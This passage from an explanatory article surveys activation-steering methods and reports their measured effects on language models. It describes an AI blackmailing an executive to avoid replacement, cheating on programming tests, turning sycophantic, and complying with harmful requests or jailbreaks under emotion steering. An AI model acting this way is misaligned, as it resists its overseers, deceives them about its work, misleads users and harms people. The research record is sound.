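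Steering toward joy made jailbreaks more likely to succeed with written instructions as well as with vectors, so the effect does not come from the vectors alone. An operator who uses either method to make an assistant more cheerful should therefore repeat its safety tests.

### Sentiment in summaries

Readers can check a summary against its source, which makes it easier to see whether steering changes the facts. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered 13 open models, with 0.6 billion to 70 billion weights, as they summarised chats, news articles and scientific papers. They computed their sentiment vector from 100 pairs of sentences, each pair containing a positive and a negative sentence on the same topic. This pairing removes the kind of difference in subject matter that may have brought restaurant talk into the 2024 outputs. A positive λ steers towards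 positive sentiment and a negative λ towards negative.

The researchers scored sentiment from −1 to 1. On news articles, the smallest Llama model averaged −0.08 with a neutral prompt. Prompting for positive outcomes and optimistic viewpoints raised this to 0.27, while the vector raised it to 0.20 at λ = 1 and 0.79 at λ = 2. In the negative direction, a prompt and λ = −1 both gave −0.30, and λ = −2 gave −0.55. The vector could push sentiment much further than these prompts did, but only at strengths that risked degrading the text.

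On Llama-3.1-8B, similarity to human-written summaries held steady at steering strengths (λ) between −1.5 and 1.5 and declined outside that range. Across the models, quality fell substantially beyond a strength of 2 in either direction. Braun and colleagues describe the model first inventing facts that suit the sentiment and then, at higher strengths, repeating words associated with it. Steering for sentiment led to more invented facts than steering for readability.

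Individual summaries can go wrong at lower values of λ than these averages suggest. In one article, the airline Finnair had to retract a claim that it did not fly over Ukraine. In the smallest Llama model's unsteered summary, the airline backtracks after criticism on social media. At λ = 1.5, the summary is still readable, but it begins with the airline being "praised for its efforts to reassure passengers", which misrepresents a public embarrassment as a success.

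Prompts barely affected the quality of the summaries. Prompts also improved more with model size than vectors did, and in the larger models the two methods controlled the text about equally well. Most of the emotion tests used models with about 8 billion weights, so they may overstate how well vectors would compete with prompts on today's largest models. No study here tested those models, and steering them requires access to activations, which commercial providers rarely give users.

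Vectors and prompts also work together. On Gemma 3 with 12 billion weights, Braun and colleagues shifted average sentiment to about 0.5 in either direction by combining a matching prompt with a λ of only 0.5 or −0.5. With the vector alone, they needed about three times that strength. The combination slightly reduced quality at these settings, and its advantage shrank as λ increased. For an operator who can access the activations, a clear instruction with a weak vector is therefore a better starting point than a strong vector alone.

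## How style vectors relate to activation addition and representation engineering

Between August 2023 and February 2024, several research teams published closely related methods for steering a model. Each method, including the DLR team's, records the model's activations for contrasting texts, derives a vector from the contrast and adds it to the activations while the model runs. The methods differ mainly in which texts they contrast, which largely determines what the vector represents.

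### Activation addition

Activation addition needs only two prompts. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, in *Activation Addition*, an early version of their 2023 paper, describe the procedure:

1. Choose a prompt with the desired property and one with its opposite, such as "Love" and "Hate", and pad the shorter one so that both have the same number of tokens.
2. Run both prompts through the model and record their activations at one layer.
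3. Subtract the second set from the first, token by token, and multiply the result by a coefficient c.
4. Add this to the activations of the user's prompt at the same layer, starting at its first token, and let the model continue.

The coefficient c sets the strength of the steering, as λ does for style vectors. Activation addition changes the activations only at the first few tokens of the prompt, but these changes affect the rest of the text because the model keeps using earlier tokens as it writes.

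With the "Love" minus "Hate" vector, GPT-2-XL continued "I hate you because" with a declaration of love. Most of the measurements, however, tested steering toward a topic. The team subtracted the activations for a blank prompt from those for "weddings" and used the difference to steer continuations of a sentence about talking to a friend. At the best layer, more than 90% of the continuations contained a word related to weddings, compared with about 2% without steering.

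Activation addition needs no labelled data, only a pair of prompts. Turner and colleagues subtract the second prompt's activations from those of the desired prompt because they found that adding the desired prompt's activations alone was less effective. But two prompts always differ in more than one respect, and the accidental differences can't be averaged out with a single pair.

Konen and colleagues reduced this problem by averaging over many labelled sentences. They also removed the need to choose an opposite for each style by subtracting the average of all the other classes. Surprise, unlike love, has no obvious opposite, and contrasting joy with sadness, anger or boredom gives a different vector each time. However, their method requires labelled examples of every class, and the vector depends on which classes the dataset includes.

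### Averaging over many pairs

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, also set out to reduce the noise of a single pair. They used hundreds of multiple-choice questions, each with one answer that shows a behaviour and one that shows the opposite. One question asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang. The program runs the question twice, once ending in the letter for "yes" and once in the letter for "no", and records the activation at that letter. The vector is the average over all questions of

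activation at the answer showing the behaviour − activation at the opposite answer

The average of the differences equals the difference of the averages, so this is the style vector formula for two classes, applied to paired data. An angry and a joyful Reddit comment usually have different topics, and averaging over many comments cancels those differences only roughly. Here both texts in a pair contain the same question, so its wording cancels almost completely. However, the program records only a single letter, not text written in the desired manner. Cao and colleagues showed an averaged vector failing on the buried-gold question, which has this same format.

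During generation, the method adds the vector at one layer to every token after the user's prompt. The researchers tested seven behaviours on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 Chat and measured the probability the model gave to the answer showing the behaviour. On the larger model, adding the vector for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) raised this probability from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. A written instruction alone gave 0.79, and the instruction with the vector gave 0.93. The sycophancy vector did not work on these questions, as the probability fell from 0.63 to 0.60 when the team added it and to 0.56 when they subtracted it.

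Diallo and colleagues write that Panickssery and colleagues developed this method independently of style vectors and "subsequently" to them. They cite the paper under Panickssery's earlier surname, Rimsky. But Panickssery and colleagues posted their paper in December 2023, before Konen and colleagues posted the style vector paper in February 2024. Posting dates don't show who had the idea first, and the style vector paper does not cite the earlier one, so the two teams may well have worked independently.

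A third method, mean-centring, also appeared in December 2023. It takes the average activation for texts with the desired property and subtracts an average over general text, so it needs no labelled examples of other styles. Its inventors used it to steer away from toxic language and to move stories towards a chosen genre. The choice of general text would matter for emotions, because subtracting the average for news articles from the average for joyful Reddit comments would produce a vector that represents Reddit as well as joy. The DLR method avoids this because all its classes come from the same dataset.

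### Representation engineering

In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) had the broader aim of understanding models by studying patterns across whole activations, whereas much other research starts from individual neurons and the connections between them. They divided this work into reading, or finding where a model represents a concept, and control, or changing that representation to alter what the model does.

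In representation engineering, researchers find a concept by putting short texts into a template that asks about it, such as "The amount of happiness is", and recording the activation at the last token, just before the model would answer. They then subtract one text's activations from another's for many pairs of texts, and use principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction along which these differences vary most. This direction, the first principal component, is the "reading vector". Between 5 and 128 texts are usually enough.

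PCA replaces the average because the texts may have no labels. Suppose four pairs give the differences (4, 1), (−4, −1), (4, −1) and (−4, 1), where the signs vary because nobody knows which text in each pair is happier. The average is (0, 0), which gives no direction, but the differences vary most along the first number, so PCA returns the direction (1, 0). PCA does not determine which end of this direction means "happier", but a few labelled examples can show this.

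The simplest form of control adds the reading vector to the activations or subtracts it, as with style vectors. Zou and colleagues point out that a fixed vector pushes every activation the same way, whatever the input. Style vectors share this limitation. As an alternative, Zou and colleagues run each prompt with two opposing instructions and use the difference between the resulting activations. This "contrast vector" is specific to the prompt and controlled the model much better, but it requires extra computation for every answer.

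Their emotion experiments used the same six basic emotions as the DLR team. GPT-4 wrote more than 1,200 short scenarios, each intended to provoke one of these emotions without naming it. Leaving the emotion unnamed is an advantage over using Reddit comments, because a vector built from those comments might partly represent emotional vocabulary. In LLaMA-2-Chat-13B, the activations for the six emotions gradually separated into distinct clusters from the early to the later layers.

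Adding an emotion's reading vector changed the model's behaviour as well as its tone. Zou and colleagues gave the model 500 harmful instructions that it normally refused. It still refused all of them when steered towards sadness, but complied with all of them when steered towards happiness. The PsySET tests later found a similar but weaker effect for joy.

Konen and colleagues do not cite Zou and colleagues, but their method fits the representation engineering framework. Zou and colleagues list the difference between cluster averages as one way to compute a reading vector, and adding a vector as one way to control a model. The style vector method uses both. The 2025 survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* also defines the field by these two steps, reading and control. Konen and colleagues wanted a practical way to adjust tone and used their probes mainly to support their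 choice of layers, while Zou and colleagues treated reading as a goal in itself.

"Representation Engineering" distinguishes four kinds of experiment: testing whether a direction predicts a concept, adding the direction to see whether behaviour changes, removing it to see whether the ability disappears, and restoring it to see whether the ability returns. Konen and colleagues (2024) did the first two. They did not test whether Alpaca-7B could still write joyfully with the joy direction removed, so their results don't show that the model relies on that direction when it writes joyful text without steering.

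### Anthropic's emotion vectors

The most detailed study of emotion vectors so far is *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic examined its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They listed 171 emotion words, from "happy" to "desperate", and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each, 12 on each of 100 topics.

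For each story, the program averages the activations from the 50th token on, by which point the emotion should be apparent. It then averages these results over all the stories for one emotion and subtracts the average across all emotions. The arithmetic is almost the same as in the DLR follow-up study, because including the target emotion in the subtracted average only shortens the vector, here by less than 1%.

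The two methods differ more in their data than in their arithmetic. Sofroniew and colleagues used the same number of stories on each topic for every emotion, so their vectors should contain little of the incidental subject matter that brought restaurant talk into the Yelp results. They also cleaned the emotion vectors by recording activations on emotionally neutral text, finding the main directions in which these varied, and removing those directions from the vectors.

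| Method | Texts contrasted | Vector | Where the program adds it | Main tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation addition | Two opposed prompts | Difference at each token | One layer, first tokens of the prompt | Topic and sentiment in GPT-2-XL |
| Contrastive activation addition | Same question with opposite answers | Average difference at the answer letter | One layer, all tokens after the prompt | Seven behaviours in Llama 2 Chat |
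| Style vectors | Sentences in one style and in all others | Difference of averages | Layers 18–20 (2024) or all layers (follow-up) | Sentiment, emotion and Shakespearean style in Alpaca-7B; emotion in a Llama 3 variant |
| Representation engineering (emotion tests) | Scenarios for six emotions | First principal component of differences | Layers where reading works well | Tone and compliance in LLaMA-2-Chat-13B |
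| Anthropic's emotion vectors | Stories about 171 emotions on the same topics | Average for one emotion minus the average for all, then cleaned | Middle layers in the preference test | Preferences and conduct in Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

Sofroniew and colleagues also measured steering strength relative to the length of a typical activation at the layer being steered, so a strength of 0.05 adds a vector 5% as long as that activation. This makes strengths easier to compare across layers and vectors than the λ values in the DLR papers.

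Their results are also consistent with the DLR team's assumption that vectors recorded while a model reads will work while it writes. The researchers recorded activations in dialogues where the user and the assistant had separate emotions. The vector for the user's emotion during the user's turn closely resembled the vector for the assistant's emotion during the assistant's turn, so this model uses much the same direction for an angry message it reads as for one it writes. The vectors for the emotion of whoever was not talking pointed in nearly unrelated directions.

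The choice of token affects which emotion the vector captures, though. At the last token before the assistant's reply, the activations mostly reflected the emotion of the coming reply. Their correlation was 0.87 with activations during the reply and 0.11 with those at the end of the user's message. A researcher who recorded activations for angry messages at this token might therefore get a vector for the calm or caring emotion of the assistant's reply.

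#### Effects on preferences and conduct

In one experiment, the model chose between pairs of activities from a list of 64, and the researchers turned its choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. Steering with the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by an average of 212 points. On the usual chess scale, if the model had been equally likely to choose either of two activities, a gain of that size would lead it to choose the higher-scoring one about 77% of the time. The "hostile" vector lowered scores by an average of 303 points.

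In another test, an earlier version of the model was in charge of a fictional company's email. It learned that it was about to be replaced and that the executive responsible was having an affair. Without steering, it tried to blackmail him in 22% of runs. Steering towards "desperate" at a strength of 0.05 raised this to 72%, while steering towards "calm" at the same strength lowered it to 0%.

The researchers also gave the model programming tasks that it could not solve honestly. As they raised the strength of the "desperate" vector from −0.1 to 0.1, the share of runs in which the model cheated to pass the tests rose from about 5% to about 70%. In one example at 0.05, the model cheated with no visible sign of desperation in its text, so a check of tone alone would have missed the vector's effect.

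Steering towards pleasant emotions also had a side effect. The "happy", "loving" and "calm" vectors made the model more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with users when it should not. When one user said that their paintings predicted disasters, the unsteered model politely suggested coincidence, but with the "loving" vector at 0.1 it called the paintings a "profound gift". This risk is more relevant than blackmail to someone who wants to make an assistant warmer.

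Sofroniew and colleagues say that the model has "functional emotions", meaning emotion-like patterns of behaviour rather than subjective experience. In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, Goldenberg and Gross (2026) reply that the vectors look more like learned representations of emotion concepts, because the vectors do not reorganise attention, decision speed and motivation as emotions do in people. The measured effects of steering are the same under either description.

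### Directions, lengths and the meaning of λ

All these methods assume a form of the linear representation hypothesis, in which a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space and its intensity to a length along that direction. Hewitt quotes a version by Chris Olah of Anthropic that makes two claims. "Composition as addition" means that a model represents two features together by adding their vectors. "Intensity as scaling" means that a stronger feature has a longer vector. Using λ to adjust how joyful the output is relies on the second claim.

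A good deal of evidence suggests that the hypothesis is at least roughly right. Simple probes detect many concepts, and adding vectors often has the intended effect. In the DLR study with human readers, ratings of most target emotions rose with λ over much of the tested range. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the main direction of variation among their 171 vectors correlated at 0.81 with human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is. But they note that a much simpler analysis of the emotion words might show the same structure.

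Hewitt, a computer scientist at Columbia University, built two counterexamples in November 2026 to the idea that scaling a vector only produces more or less of the same effect. The first is the trained vector already mentioned, which steers towards a different task at each of four strengths even though its direction never changes.

This is possible because the steering rule is linear but the rest of the model is not. Suppose one part of a later layer produces gloomy words only when a certain number is between 2 and 3, and another part produces French only when that number is between 5 and 6. Raising the number from 2.5 to 5.5 would then switch the output from gloomy words to French instead of making it gloomier.

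For the second counterexample, Hewitt trained two vectors that each steer towards one task, but whose sum steers towards an unrelated third task. An operator who wants answers that are both joyful and Shakespearean therefore cannot assume that adding the two style vectors will work, even if each works alone.

One objection is that Hewitt's vectors are unnatural, because he used optimisation to find vectors with strange properties, whereas a difference of means summarises activations that the model produced on real text. He answers that averages of activations in a space with thousands of dimensions are odd too, and that trained vectors have given better steering results. He argues that anyone who thinks the distinction matters should define "natural" precisely and show that the definition rules out his counterexamples. He accepts that such a definition may exist, and that some directions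 may really be linear.

This answer is convincing against the general hypothesis, since one counterexample is enough to show that a direction's meaning can change with its strength. It is weaker evidence about ordinary style vectors, because optimisation can find rare exceptions and Hewitt's result doesn't estimate how often a difference of means would behave this way.

Other research gives some reason to doubt that steering vectors match a model's own concepts. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla analyzed steering vectors for 950 concepts with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into recurring and often interpretable components. If the vectors encoded the concepts, the matching components should have been among the strongest. They were in at most 0.4% of cases, no more often than expected by chance. The autoencoder could also be at fault, and the concepts were not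 specifically emotions, so the result doesn't rule out a real direction for joy.

*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) found that steering worked better when the activation differences between individual pairs of training examples pointed in similar directions. Researchers can measure this agreement before generating any text. Low agreement would suggest that the average difference does not represent a single coherent direction.

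Anthropic's "angry" vector shows that a difference of means can also have effects that do not grow steadily with strength. In the blackmail test, the blackmail rate peaked at a strength of about 0.025 and fell at higher strengths. At 0.1, the model was so furious that it revealed the affair to the whole company, which left it with nothing to threaten. The anger seems to have intensified as expected while its effect on behaviour changed, so strength may control the intensity of tone without controlling behaviour in the same way.

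For style vectors, λ is best calibrated separately for each vector and model. If tests at 0.15 and 0.25 both give clear and increasingly joyful text, 0.20 will probably do so too. These tests are a poor guide to what happens at 0.6 or when the program adds a second vector, and changes in the model's behavior have to be tested for as well.
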